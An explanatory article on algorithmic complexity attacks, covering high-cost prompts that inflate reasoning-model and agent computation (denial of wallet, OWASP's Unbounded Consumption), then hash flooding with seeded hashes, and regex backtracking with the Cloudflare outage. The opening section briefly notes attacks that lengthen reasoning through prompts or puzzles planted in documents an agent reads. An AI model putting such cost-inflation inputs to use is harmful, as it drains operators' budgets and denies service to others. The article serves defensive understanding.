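# Algorithmic complexity attacks on reasoning models and agents

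## How an input can control the cost of computing an answer

In an algorithmic complexity attack, someone sends a program an input of ordinary size and valid form, chosen to push the program towards its slowest behaviour. The program spends far more time on this input than on others of the same length, leaving less time for other users. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) described this class of attack and demonstrated it on hash tables, which many programs use to look things up by name. Regular-expression engines, which search text for patterns, had the same weakness. Engineers have since repaired both by limiting the work an input can cause, adding randomness that attackers cannot predict, and using algorithms with a guaranteed bound on their running time.

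Reasoning models are language models trained to write intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of steps depends on the input. The work done by agents, which are models that repeatedly call themselves and tools such as a web browser, also depends on the input. Researchers have already lengthened the reasoning of commercial models, some with short prompts and others with irrelevant puzzles placed in documents. This suggests that these systems share the weakness that hash tables and regular-expression engines had, but leaves open which of the old repairs still work. Judging how serious the problem is requires a few definitions from earlier research on complexity attacks and some idea of how a language model uses computation.

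### Average case, worst case and amplification

The *average case* is the work a program does on a typical input. The *worst case* is the proven maximum over all inputs of a given size. For example, a simple binary search tree stores each new item by comparing it with items already in the tree and going left or right at each branch. If 1,000 items arrive in random order, building the tree takes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If the same items arrive already sorted, the tree becomes a single chain and each new item must be compared with all the earlier ones, which takes 499,500 comparisons in total. This is the worst case, because no item can be compared with more than all the items before it. The sorted input is the same length as the random one.

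Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 45. This is the *amplification factor*, the cost of an attacked request divided by the cost of a comparable normal request. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of such attacks on neural networks, write it as

$$AF = \frac{M(x_{\text{attack}})}{\text{median}\; M(x_{\text{normal}})}$$

where $M$ is whatever the researcher measures (tokens, seconds, energy) and the median runs over normal requests that match the attack in model, settings and hardware. The choice of normal requests matters a lot: against a question that draws a two-word reply, almost anything looks like an enormous attack. Some papers also use a similar name for a different quantity, the number of output tokens divided by the number of input tokens. In Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, for instance, the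 same set of prompts averages about 287 on that measure while drawing only six to seven times as many tokens as normal queries. Only the smaller number is an amplification factor in the sense used here.

In a flood attack, by contrast, the attacker sends a huge number of requests, or very large ones, and the operator responds by limiting requests per sender, filtering, and keeping spare capacity. A complexity attack relies on the work each request causes, so it often passes filters that count requests or measure their size, as Gu and colleagues point out. An attacker can also combine the two. If each request causes 25 times the usual work, a twenty-fifth of the traffic causes the same total work.

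### One token at a time

A language model handles text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. It first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill. It then generates the output one token at a time, computing each new token from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. This second stage, called decoding, usually ends when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the output. Otherwise the serving software has to stop decoding. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways it can do so: a length cap set in advance, or a stop signal from a separate controller during generation.

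The model's own output therefore determines the number of rounds, whatever the length of the prompt. A ten-token question can have a one-word answer or a ten-page one. A reasoning model runs the same loop but generates its working before the answer. The tokens of the working are called *reasoning tokens*. A chat application may hide them from the user, but the provider's machines still compute every one, and providers that charge by the token bill for them.

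Liu and colleagues give a first approximation of what a request costs:

$$C \approx \kappa \,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{reasoning}} + L_{\text{answer}})$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cost of one token, including computation, memory and energy, and the three $L$s are the numbers of tokens in the input, the reasoning and the answer. Suppose two differently worded questions are each 100 tokens long and get 200-token answers. If the model writes 500 reasoning tokens for the first and 20,000 for the second, the requests total 800 and 20,300 tokens. At an illustrative price of a thousandth of a cent per token, they cost 0.8 cents and 20.3 cents, an amplification factor of about 25. Someone who sees only the questions and answers would see two requests of the same size.

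Some tokens take more time or computation than others, but the formula counts them all equally. Prompt tokens take less time than generated ones because the hardware can process them in parallel. And in a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, each new token draws on all the tokens before it, so later tokens take more computation. In the example, the number of generated tokens grows by a factor of 29, from 700 to 20,200, but the number of these look-backs to earlier tokens grows by a factor of about 650, from some 315,000 to 206 million. Look-backs are only part of the work, and how large a part depends on the model and the hardware, so the total work grows by a factor somewhere between the two. The formula probably understates the gap for very long reasoning, but it is still useful because most experiments report token counts.

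A short argument settled the maximum for the search tree, but the maximum for a real language model is usually unknown. If a 100-token question draws 20,000 reasoning tokens, another question of that length might draw more. The only maximum that is easy to establish is the one the operator imposes, for example by having the serving software end every response at 32,000 tokens. Researchers mostly have not proved how close a prompt of a given length can bring a given model to that limit. Instead, they search for inputs that require a lot of computation and report the most demanding ones they find. Gu and colleagues therefore reserve the term "worst case" for a proven or exhaustively established maximum, and a demanding input found by search is better called a *high-cost input*. A measured amplification factor of 25 shows that an attacker can achieve at least that much under the test conditions,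 but a better search may find more. Likewise, a defence that holds against every known high-cost input may fail against a new one.

Random sampling also complicates the measurements. Language models normally pick each token by sampling, so the same prompt can give a short response on one run and a long one on the next. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (April 2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On average over the prompts, the 99th-percentile response was 10.8 times as long as the median response to the same prompt, even though no attacker was involved. One very long response is therefore weak evidence that a prompt generally takes a lot of computation to answer, and a convincing study has to run each prompt several times.

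### Longer reasoning as a feature

Developers deliberately let the amount of computation vary. *Inference-time scaling* means getting better answers by using more computation when the model is used, rather than when it is trained. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as letting a model deliberate longer, measured in tokens generated or lines of reasoning explored, and cites work in which smaller models given a well-allocated computing budget beat larger ones on difficult problems.

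Hariri and colleagues distinguish three ways to use the extra computation. A system can extend a single line of reasoning, generate several complete attempts and then vote or pick among them, or search over unfinished attempts, dropping weak ones and continuing promising ones. The second method multiplies the reasoning and answer terms of the cost formula by the number of attempts. Sixteen attempts at the question above that takes 500 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer generate 11,200 tokens, though no single attempt is unusually long.

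How much extra computation helps depends on the task and the method, and Hariri and colleagues explicitly allow for accuracy that does not rise with the budget. But it helps often enough that nobody wants to remove it, which limits the comparison with hash tables. A hash table returns the same result on its slow path as on its fast one, so an engineer can eliminate the slow path without users losing anything. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens may be stuck on a worthless puzzle or solving a problem that needs that many, so any limit that stops the wasted work will sometimes stop useful work too.

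### Who pays

Who bears the extra cost depends on the billing. Under a flat subscription, the user pays a fixed fee, and Liu and colleagues note that the provider absorbs nearly all of the extra cost. Providers limit how much subscribers can use, but a limit on the number of messages does not cap the cost of each one. On the figures above, a subscriber who uses a full allowance of 100 messages a day costs the provider 80 cents a day by asking the cheap question each time and $20.30 by asking the expensive one.

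A subscription fee does not limit how much a user's requests can cost the provider. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (June 2026) reported an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had run long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscription plans. The firm estimated that the $200 plan, if fully used, could cost OpenAI 70 times its price. This estimate is for heavy use without an attack, and most subscribers use far less.

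When a model provider bills by the token, an attacker who pays for his own requests mostly harms himself. But many applications pay the provider on behalf of their users. For example, a shop may pay for every token its customer support chatbot uses, so a stranger who sends the chatbot high-cost inputs runs up the shop's bill. Security practitioners call this *denial of wallet*, by analogy with *denial of service*, which means making a service slow or unavailable to its users. The same request can do both, because the computation also occupies hardware that other users are waiting for. If the model also reads web pages or files, the attacker may be someone who wrote one of them rather than the person who types the question.

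The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, covers these attacks under "Unbounded Consumption" in its list for applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the category to applications that allow users "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", where an inference is one use of the model. The category is much wider than complexity attacks and includes floods of requests, inputs too long for the model, and copying a model by querying it many times. Even its description of denial of wallet involves an attacker starting a high volume of operations. Complexity attacks fit its entry on resource-intensive queries, which are inputs crafted to trigger a model's most computationally demanding processing.

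The category ranked tenth of ten in the 2025 edition and sixth in the next, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3, 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, the new text shifts the emphasis from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which the attacker spends almost nothing and the victim a great deal, and lists reasoning models among the things that multiply the cost of a single crafted input. It also says that limiting the number of requests is no longer sufficient, and recommends controls that count tokens, spending caps, and mechanisms that halt a runaway agent. The higher rank is some evidence that practitioners worry more than they did, but it is poor evidence of how often complexity attacks happen, because a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking, with a set of 7,714 recorded incidents determining the rest,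 and because the category also includes overspending through stolen credentials.

### Four tests

Hash tables, translation models and coding agents have little in common as software, so comparing them requires questions that apply to all of them. Four will do:

1. Does the cost depend on the content of the input, and not just on its size?
2. Can an outsider choose that content?
3. Is the input cheap to send, compared with the work it causes?
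4. Does normal capacity planning assume the average?

A system is exposed when the answer to all four questions is yes, and a repair works by changing at least one answer to no. For the search tree, the answer to the first question is always yes, but the answer to the second is yes only when the items come from strangers, so a tree that holds a company's own product codes is not exposed.

For reasoning models, the answer to the first question is yes, as the two 100-token questions illustrate. The second depends on the deployment. Anyone can write to a public chatbot, but an outsider can't send input to a tool that reads only its owner's files unless the owner connects it to email or the web. The third depends on the resources needed both to find an input that triggers heavy computation and to send it. Gu and colleagues recommend that researchers report both amounts, including failed attempts.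 A search that takes days of computing may still be worthwhile if the attacker can reuse the result thousands of times, but not if it works only once.

The fourth test concerns the people who run the system. Programmers accept a hash table's bad worst case because, as Crosby and Wallach observed, it almost never occurs by accident, but an attacker can cause it deliberately by choosing the inputs. Operators of language models may be tempted to reason the same way, since most of their traffic takes little computation. In the production data behind *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), most responses were between 10 and 1,000 tokens long, and most requests had outputs shorter than their inputs. Reasoning models fit this pattern less well. *ServeGen* (2025), which also studied production traffic, found that outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were longer and more variable than those of ordinary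 models, with reasoning that could average four times the length of the answer. A request with 20,000 reasoning tokens and a 200-token answer has a ratio of 100. An operator who bought hardware for a ratio of four can handle a few such requests among thousands of normal ones, but has no reason to expect only a few once someone is sending them on purpose.

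## Hash tables: colliding keys and the secret seed

A hash table stores items under keys, such as a customer's record under an email address, so that a program can find any item without searching through the rest. The table has a row of numbered *buckets*. To store an item, the program runs its key through a *hash function*, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a large number called the *hash value*. It then divides the hash value by the number of buckets, and the remainder is the bucket number. If the hash value is 1,234,567 and the table has 8 buckets, the remainder is 7, so the item goes into bucket 7. To find the item later, the program repeats the calculation and goes straight to that bucket.

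Sometimes two different keys land in the same bucket, which is called a *collision*. The simplest design handles this by keeping a list of keys in each bucket. Before adding a key, the program compares it with every key on the list to check for a duplicate. As long as the keys spread out over enough buckets, most lists are very short and the comparisons take little time.

### From 40,000 comparisons to four billion

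While the table fills up, the program compares two keys only if they share a bucket, and it does so once, when the later of the two arrives. The total number of comparisons is therefore the number of pairs of keys that share a bucket. Among $n$ keys there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If the hash function spreads the keys evenly over $b$ buckets, about one pair in $b$ shares a bucket, so the program can expect to make about

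$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2b}$$

comparisons. For 90,000 keys and 100,000 buckets this comes to about 40,500, or fewer than one comparison for every two keys. But if all the keys land in one bucket, every pair counts:

$$\frac{90{,}000 \times 89{,}999}{2} = 4{,}049{,}955{,}000$$

The table has become one long list, and filling it takes as many comparisons as putting 90,000 sorted items into the simple search tree described earlier. Doubling the number of keys would quadruple the comparisons. Programs usually add buckets when a table gets crowded, but this does not help if the keys have identical hash values, because dividing those values by the new number of buckets still leaves identical remainders.

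The chance that $n$ random keys all share one of $b$ buckets is $(1/b)^{n-1}$. For ten keys and 100,000 buckets, that is one in $10^{45}$.

### What Crosby and Wallach measured

According to Crosby and Wallach, an attack on a hash table has three requirements: the hash function must be deterministic and known to the attacker, the attacker must be able to supply or predict the keys, and enough of those keys must reach the program to slow it down noticeably. The first requirement was easy to meet in 2003, because many programs used simple public hash functions that gave the same values on every machine. Keeping the function secret would not have fixed this, since Crosby and Wallach assume that an attacker can read the program's source code.

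Their clearest result came from Perl, a programming language with built-in hash tables. They tested two versions of Perl that use different hash functions. For each version, they prepared about 90,000 strings, each 24 characters long, that all had the same hash value under that version's function. Preparing both sets took about an hour of computing. They then loaded each set into both versions. Perl 5.6.1 took 6,506 seconds to load the set made for it, and Perl 5.8.0 took 6,838 seconds to load its own. Each version loaded the other's set in under 2 seconds, so the amplification factors are at least 3,250 and 3,400.

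This comparison is unusually good because each set of strings served as the control for the other. Both sets had the same number of strings of the same length, and the strings were not inherently slow to process. They took almost two hours with one hash function and almost no time with another. The most successful repair relies on this dependence on the hash function.

The second experiment tested Bro, an intrusion detector then in use, which watches network traffic for signs of attack. To detect scans for open ports, Bro kept a hash table of the ports each outside address had contacted. Crosby and Wallach first ran Bro on recorded packets at its own pace. It took 0.86 minutes to process about 64,000 random packets and 44.5 minutes to process the same number of attack packets, an amplification factor of about 52. Almost all of the difference came from time spent on the hash table, which rose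 from about a second to nearly 44 minutes.

The researchers then sent attack packets to a running Bro server, which slowed it from about 1,200 packets a second to about 24. Even at 16 kilobits a second, a fraction of a dial-up modem's capacity, the attack packets arrived faster than Bro could process them. Bro dropped 31% of its traffic when the attack packets came in plain sequence and 71% when the researchers ordered them for greater effect. An intrusion detector does not inspect the packets it drops, so someone could use this attack to hide another.

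The Bro server was an old 450 MHz machine, and the researchers had shortened one of Bro's timeouts to speed up the tests. A plain flood of about 400 kilobits a second would also have overwhelmed it, but the complexity attack used only a twenty-fifth of that bandwidth. That ratio is more useful than the 71% because it compares the attack with the same attacker's alternative.

Colliding keys did less damage to the web cache Squid, which took 14.57 minutes to load about 143,000 colliding web addresses, only 1.4 times the 10.55 minutes it took to load random ones. Presumably the hash table accounted for a small part of Squid's work on each address. The damage depends on how much of a program's time goes into the part that an attacker can slow down, so measuring it requires timing the whole program.

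### Limits on size and search

The simplest repair is to keep $n$ small. The web server Apache once combined header fields (the lines of information at the top of a web request) with code whose running time grew with the square of the number of fields. After an attack, its developers limited requests to 100 fields by default. A hundred fields form only 4,950 pairs, which a web server can process quickly. The limit also blocks harmless requests with more than 100 fields, but few legitimate requests have close to that many.

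A program can also limit the search instead of the table. Dan Bernstein's DNS cache, which stores the network addresses of domain names, stops searching a bucket after 100 entries and treats the name as absent. 90,000 lookups therefore need at most about 9 million comparisons, however badly the keys collide. Bernstein included the limit in the first release in 1999, four years before Crosby and Wallach published, with a code comment about "hash flooding", which became the usual name for this attack.

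The cache can give up when a bucket is full because it can look up the address again. *SipHash* (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012) points out that most programs can't do this because they need to store all the data they receive. If a shop's program dropped a customer's record because its bucket was full, it would avoid slowing down but give wrong results.

A limit on a table's size also has to be low enough to keep searches fast. Crosby and Wallach relay a report from the security researcher Florian Weimer about the table where Linux stored routes for network packets. The table had a maximum size, yet 400 packets a second were enough to overload a server with four processors. Whoever set the maximum was probably thinking about memory, but a table that fits easily in memory can still take far too long to search.

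### Balanced trees

Another repair is to use a data structure without a slow case to exploit. Unlike the simple search tree, a balanced tree, such as a red-black tree, rearranges itself as items arrive so that no branch becomes much longer than the others. A perfectly balanced tree of 90,000 keys has 17 levels, so storing or finding a key takes at most 17 comparisons. A red-black tree can be up to about twice as deep, so storing all 90,000 keys takes at most about 3 million comparisons, compared with 4 billion for the overloaded bucket. This bound holds for every input, so the defense requires no secret and works even if the attacker knows the program perfectly.

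A tree is slower than a hash table on ordinary inputs. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2012) timed both structures in Java with 16,384 strings. A hash table took 0.002 seconds on average when the strings were random and 1.1 seconds when they all collided, while a tree took 0.005 seconds. So the tree took two and a half times as long as the hash table on random strings but was about 220 times as fast during an attack. The difference of three thousandths of a second on random strings matters because programs use hash tables constantly, and programmers chose them for their speed. A tree also needs keys that can be put in order, as text can be alphabetically, and some other kinds of data have no such order.

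A hash table can incur this overhead only when necessary. Since version 8, Java's standard hash map has stored a short bucket as a list and converted it to a balanced tree when it grows long. Buckets are nearly always short in ordinary use, so users keep the speed of a hash table. If an attacker forces thousands of keys into one bucket, the map searches a tree rather than a long list.

### A secret seed

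Crosby and Wallach instead recommended making the hash table's hash function unpredictable. When the program starts, it picks a random number, the *seed*, and uses it in every hash calculation. An attacker can still read the source code, but without the seed he does not know which keys will collide. A secret seed in effect gives every running copy of a program its own hash function, so strings chosen to collide in one copy should be harmless to another, just as the strings for Perl 5.6.1 were harmless to Perl 5.8.0.

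The mathematics for this already existed. In 1979 Carter and Wegman had introduced *universal hashing*, which picks a function at random from a whole family of them. Their original construction cuts the text into pieces $m_1, m_2, \ldots$, treats each piece as a number, and computes

$$h(m) = (k_0 + k_1 m_1 + k_2 m_2 + \cdots) \bmod p$$

where $p$ is a large prime number and the $k$s are the random numbers that make up the seed. What makes a family universal is a guarantee about pairs. For any two different texts, the probability that they collide is at most some small number $\epsilon$, and this probability concerns only the choice of the seed. Since the number of comparisons is the number of colliding pairs, the expected total for any $n$ keys is at most

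$$\epsilon \, \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

If $\epsilon$ is one in 100,000, then 90,000 keys lead to about 40,500 comparisons on average, the same figure as before. The earlier figure assumed random keys, but this one holds for any keys chosen without information about the seed, including the most malicious. The average is now over the program's random choice of seed, which an attacker can't influence.

The secret seed changes which inputs are slow to process and hides which ones they are, but it does not remove the worst case. For every seed there are sets of keys that all collide, and anyone who learned the seed could compute one.

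Programmers could add a seed to existing software because it does not change which record a lookup returns. The bucket number only determines where the program looks, and the program compares the full key before returning a record. Two copies with different seeds therefore return the same record for the same email address. The order in which a table lists its contents may change, but this matters only to programs that relied on that order. A language model has no such obvious separation between how it searches and what it answers.

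The main objection to universal hashing was that it was slower. Crosby and Wallach tested short keys under conditions designed to resemble real use, and their universal function processed 33 megabytes a second, compared with 50 for the fastest insecure function they tried. The gap was wider when the data was already in the processor's cache. But hashing is only one part of what a program does. In preliminary tests on two Perl scripts that did little except use hash tables, the universal function changed the running time by no more than 10% in either direction. They concluded that there was "no excuse" for not at least benchmarking such functions in production systems.

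Many developers did not follow the advice. In December 2011, eight years after the 2003 paper, Klink and Wälde showed that several widely used web platforms were still vulnerable. In an example that Aumasson and Bernstein cite, 500 kilobytes of form data kept a PHP server busy for a minute. In *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded*, Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet tentatively trace the idea to a magazine article from July 1998, five years before the 2003 paper.

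Developers now hurried to add seeds, but some of their schemes were weak. Universal hashing guarantees protection only against an attacker who learns nothing about the seed, and hash tables can leak information about it. A lookup takes slightly longer when the bucket already holds another key, and some programs list a table's contents in an order that depends on the hash values. The Carter–Wegman formula is linear, so each collision an attacker notices gives an equation in the secret numbers. Aumasson and Bernstein argue that a moderate number of observations is enough to solve for them. They found the same weakness in many of the defences others had proposed since December. Python's new optional protection, released in April 2012, had a different flaw, and they recovered its secret from only two hash values.

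Their own proposal, SipHash, is a hash function with a 128-bit secret seed. They designed it so that even an attacker who sees the hash values of many texts of his choosing cannot predict the value of another. SipHash is therefore meant to resist stronger attackers than universal hashing does, but the evidence for its security is weaker. The bound for universal hashing is a theorem that assumes the attacker sees no hash values, whereas confidence in SipHash rests on failed attempts to break it. This isn't much of an objection, because cryptographers accept most ciphers on the same basis.

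SipHash is also fast. On one processor, it took 141 cycles to hash a 16-byte text. CityHash and SpookyHash, two popular functions without the same security, took 82 and 126 cycles, and MD5, an older cryptographic function, took 600.

Even if the hash function is perfect, an attacker who can detect collisions can collect colliding keys by trial and error. Aumasson and Bernstein calculate that finding $n$ colliding keys this way takes about $n^2$ attempts when the table has about $n$ buckets. A thousand colliding keys would take about a million attempts, whereas an attacker who could predict the hash values would need to send only the thousand keys. The attack is still possible, but it requires so much traffic that an ordinary flood may be the better option.

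### Two gaps in Node.js

Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on web servers, relies on V8, the JavaScript engine Google develops for its Chrome browser. According to *V8 hash seed timing attack*, Node.js got its final fix for hash flooding in January 2012, the month after researchers announced the problem at a conference, but the problem returned more than thirteen years later.

Node.js' *Tuesday, July 15, 2025 Security Releases* (2025) announced a fix for a high-severity flaw in version 24. That version included a release of V8 with a new hash function, rapidhash, for which attackers could produce collisions without knowing the seed. The engineer Joyee Cheung (2026) explains in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8* that rapidhash depends on several constants, which a gap in the configuration had left at the same fixed values everywhere.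 Node.js temporarily went back to a seeded hash function, and later versions generate the constants at random when the program starts.

The V8 team did not regard the flaw as a security vulnerability. The people who changed the hash function were mainly building for browsers, where, as Cheung notes, a malicious page usually slows down only its own tab, and the user can close it. A Node.js server, however, handles many users' requests in a single loop, so one request that blocks the loop delays all the others.

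The second gap affected every version that Node.js then supported. When text looked like a whole number, such as "1234", V8 used the number and the text's length as the hash value, without any seed. The earlier repairs had concentrated on ordinary text, which attackers can more often get into a server's tables. But any server that reads data in the common JSON format from strangers could receive thousands of number-like strings, and Cheung reports that about 2 megabytes of them could make a powerful laptop hang for about half a minute. The fix came out on March 24, 2026, and Node.js' *Tuesday, March 24, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) rated the flaw as medium severity.

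V8 left these strings unseeded so that it could turn "1234" back into a number by reading the number out of the stored hash value, which is much faster than parsing the text again. A function like SipHash would have made that impossible, because nobody can reverse it. Cheung therefore needed a function that outsiders couldn't predict but that the program holding the secret could easily reverse.

One of the simplest candidates combined each number with a secret one through *exclusive or*, which flips some of its binary digits. This is reversible and very fast, but useless as a defence, because numbers that would have shared a bucket all move to the same new one. A seed protects a table only if it changes which keys collide. The final version uses three rounds, each of which shifts and mixes the digits and then multiplies by a secret number. On four standard benchmark suites, its effect ranged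 from 0.15% slower to 0.2% faster, within measurement noise.

Cheung calls the result "minimally" resistant and does not claim that it would withstand an attacker who can see the hash values. The argument is that a remote attacker can't see them, because V8 never reveals them directly and because network delays, other users' data and routine memory clean-up hide the differences in timing. In 2012, Aumasson and Bernstein had argued for the opposite approach of assuming that everything except the seed leaks, so that nobody has to check how much each application reveals. That rule is safer for a component that thousands of unknown programs will use. But following it here would have required giving up the fast conversion, and many servers also limit the size of requests. Express, a popular framework for Node.js servers, rejects requests larger than 100 kilobytes by default. If the delay grows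 with the square of the request's size, a 100-kilobyte request would have delayed the unrepaired version by less than a tenth of a second.

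## Regular expressions: backtracking, time limits and linear-time engines

An attack on a hash table takes thousands of keys, but an attack on some regular expressions takes only one text of about 30 characters. A regular expression, or *regex*, is a pattern that describes a set of texts. Programs use regexes for tasks such as checking whether a form field looks like an email address or spotting suspicious web requests. Most characters in a pattern stand for themselves, but a few have special meanings. A dot matches any character, a plus sign means "one or more of the preceding item", and an asterisk means "zero or more". So `a+` matches "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on. A *regex engine* is the software that compares patterns with texts.

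### Thirty letters, 500 million attempts

Many patterns can match the same text in more than one way. A *backtracking* engine picks one alternative and continues. If the match fails later, the engine returns to its latest choice and tries the next alternative. It reports no match only after every combination has failed.

The textbook example of a problematic pattern is `(a+)+`, which means one or more groups, each made of one or more a's. Suppose a program requires the whole text to fit this pattern, and someone enters "aaa!". The exclamation mark makes a match impossible, but a simple backtracking engine still tries every way of dividing the three a's into groups: one group of three, two then one, one then two, and three single letters.

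A run of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps between letters, and each gap either separates two groups or does not. The number of divisions is therefore

$$2^{\,n-1}$$

which is 512 for 10 letters, 524,288 for 20 and 536,870,912 for 30. At an illustrative 10 million attempts a second, 30 letters would take almost a minute and 40 letters about 15 hours. (The engine also tries divisions that stop before the last letter, which roughly doubles the total.) Without the exclamation mark, the same 30 letters match at the first attempt. The expensive texts are the ones that almost match.

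Other patterns slow the engine less. With `a*a*`, the engine only has to divide the run of letters in two, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Because this growth is *polynomial*, not *exponential* as in the first example, an attacker needs a much longer text to exploit the pattern.

### Following every possibility at once

Ken Thompson published a way around this in 1968. The engine reads the text once and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern that it could have reached so far, instead of trying one alternative at a time. In `(a+)+`, the only such place after any number of letters is just past the "a". From there, the text can end or continue with another "a", in the same group or a new one. What may come next doesn't depend on which of the half a billion divisions led there, so the engine doesn't keep track of them. It takes one step for each letter and rejects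 the text at the exclamation mark, on step 31.

The list can never be longer than the number of places in the pattern, which limits the work per character. The total time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and engines with this guarantee do *linear-time matching*. Preparing a large pattern can still take a lot of time or memory. For example, a pattern that matches exactly 1,000 digits may expand into 1,000 places. A program that accepts patterns from strangers therefore needs a further limit. *RE2, a regular expression library*, Google's documentation for a widely used linear-time engine, describes a configurable memory budget for this purpose.

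A backtracking engine can get much of the same benefit through *memoization*. Whenever an attempt fails, the engine records the place in the pattern and the position in the text, and never tries that combination again. A pattern with 10 places and a text of 30 characters have only about 300 combinations, so an engine that makes millions of attempts must be repeating combinations.

A pattern defines a set of texts, and both kinds of engine decide whether a given text belongs to that set. For patterns that both engines support, an engineer can therefore replace a backtracking engine with a linear-time one and reduce the worst-case running time without changing which texts match. A substitute for a model's reasoning that uses less compute would also need to preserve the answers. Engineers still have to test the replacement engine, because engines differ in details such as which part of a text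 they report as the match.

### The Cloudflare outage

On July 2, 2019, a slow regular expression at Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects other companies' web traffic, disrupted its customers' websites around the world for 27 minutes. No attacker was involved, according to the company's own account, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019).

At 13:42 UTC an engineer released a new rule for Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests for signs of attack. The rule was in a trial mode that blocked nothing, but the firewall still ran its pattern on real traffic. Within seconds the rule was on machines worldwide. Their processors went to nearly 100% load, visitors saw error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic. Some staff suspected a new kind of attack. By 14:00 the team had ruled that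 out and identified the firewall as the cause, but they had trouble logging in to their internal tools, which depended on the failing network. They shut the firewall down at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later.

The slow part of the pattern amounted to `.*.*=.*`, or "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The engine can divide the text before the equals sign between the first two parts in many ways. Graham-Cumming counted the engine's steps on texts made of "x=" followed by a run of x's. It took 23 steps with one x in the run, 33 with two, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts fit the formula $k^2 + 7k + 15$, where $k$ is the length of the run, so the growth is quadratic. A text of 20 x's with no equals sign, which cannot match, took 4,067 steps.

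A later Cloudflare post called the growth exponential, but judging by these counts, polynomial growth seems to have been enough. The firewall runs most of its rules on nearly every request, so one slow rule affects almost all traffic. Ordinary requests took enough processing time to cause an outage.

Several safeguards had failed or were missing. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a protection against excessive processor use while reworking the firewall to use less processor time. The tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests, but not how much computation the rules took. Cloudflare also released firewall rules without the gradual rollout it used for other software, so it could respond quickly to new threats.

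Afterwards Cloudflare restored the lost protection, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand, and began adding performance tests and a gradual rollout for rules that were not urgent. It also replaced the backtracking engine with one modelled on RE2. Cloudflare's *Making the WAF 40% faster* (2020) reports that the change made no measurable difference to overall processor use but sped up the slowest requests. The first version of the replacement used "a staggering amount of memory", which engineers fixed by letting parts of the firewall share a cache.

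### Changing the engine

Cox (2007) complained in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast* that the standard interpreters of many programming languages still used backtracking, although Thompson's faster method was nearly 40 years old. It was used in only a few places, notably most versions of the search tools awk and grep. Google began using RE2 in 2006 and released it publicly in 2010. *RE2* (2010) explains that many Google systems accepted regexes and processed large amounts of data, so exponential running time would have been a serious problem.

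Many languages now have some protection. Bhuiyan, Çakar and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a systematic review of 35 papers on these attacks, also examined the engines of nine languages:

| Language | Protection | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Go, Rust | Linear-time engine | Yes |
| JavaScript (Node.js) | Additional linear-time engine (2020) | No |
| C# (.NET) | Time limit (2012), additional linear-time engine (2022) | No |
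| Ruby | Memoization, with a time limit for other patterns (2022) | Yes |
| Java | Limited memoization (2016) | Yes |
| PHP, Perl | Limits on the number of steps | Yes |
| Python | None | – |

Linear-time engines give up some features. One is the *backreference*, which requires part of the text to repeat an earlier part, as in a pattern that finds doubled words such as "the the". Thompson's method can't handle backreferences because it keeps only a list of places in the pattern, which doesn't record the earlier word. Most linear-time engines also lack *lookaround*, which sets conditions on the text before or after a match. Davis, Coghlan and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in Practice*, found that 97% of the patterns they collected from npm and 93% of those from PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python code, used only features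 that a linear-time engine can support. Node.js falls back on backtracking for the rest, so those patterns can still be slow.

Linear-time engines are not always faster on ordinary input. RE2 can be slower than backtracking engines at finding matches for complex patterns, according to the reference site Regular-Expressions.info. RE2's advantage is a guaranteed limit on how long a failed match takes.

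Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the newer protections on 1,000 patterns that a detection tool had predicted to be slow. They ran the patterns on the older and latest versions of several engines, with any optional protection switched on. Substantially fewer patterns were slow on the latest versions. No exponential cases remained in JavaScript or C#, but some did in Ruby and Java, and polynomial cases remained in JavaScript and Java. The results for JavaScript and C# are a best case, because their protection is optional and most programmers probably never switch it on.

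Bhuiyan and colleagues also attacked small web servers that used libraries with known weaknesses, and measured the effect on other users. When they sent 5,000-character inputs to the code scanner Semgrep, about 75% of other users' requests timed out. After they replaced Python's standard engine with RE2, none did. For Black, a tool that formats Python code, the share fell from 72% to 14%. Two libraries could not run with RE2.

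### Time and step limits

A program can instead keep the backtracking engine and stop it after a set time or number of steps. .NET lets programmers set a time limit for each match. PHP, which uses the same PCRE library as Cloudflare's old firewall, limits the number of times the engine may backtrack. These limits work with every feature of the pattern language, including backreferences.

A time limit caps the damage from each request but doesn't prevent it. If a match normally takes 0.1 milliseconds and the limit is 100 milliseconds, an attacker can still make a match take 1,000 times as long as normal, and ten such requests a second would keep one processor core fully busy. A lower limit reduces this amplification but interrupts more legitimate matches.

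A time limit also leaves the match undecided when it stops the engine, so the program has to choose how to treat the input. A firewall that allows unfinished matches would let an attacker through if his request were slow enough to check, and one that blocks them would turn away some innocent customers. Rejecting the input is usually safer for a sign-up form, where the user can try again. A linear-time engine avoids this choice because it always finishes the match.

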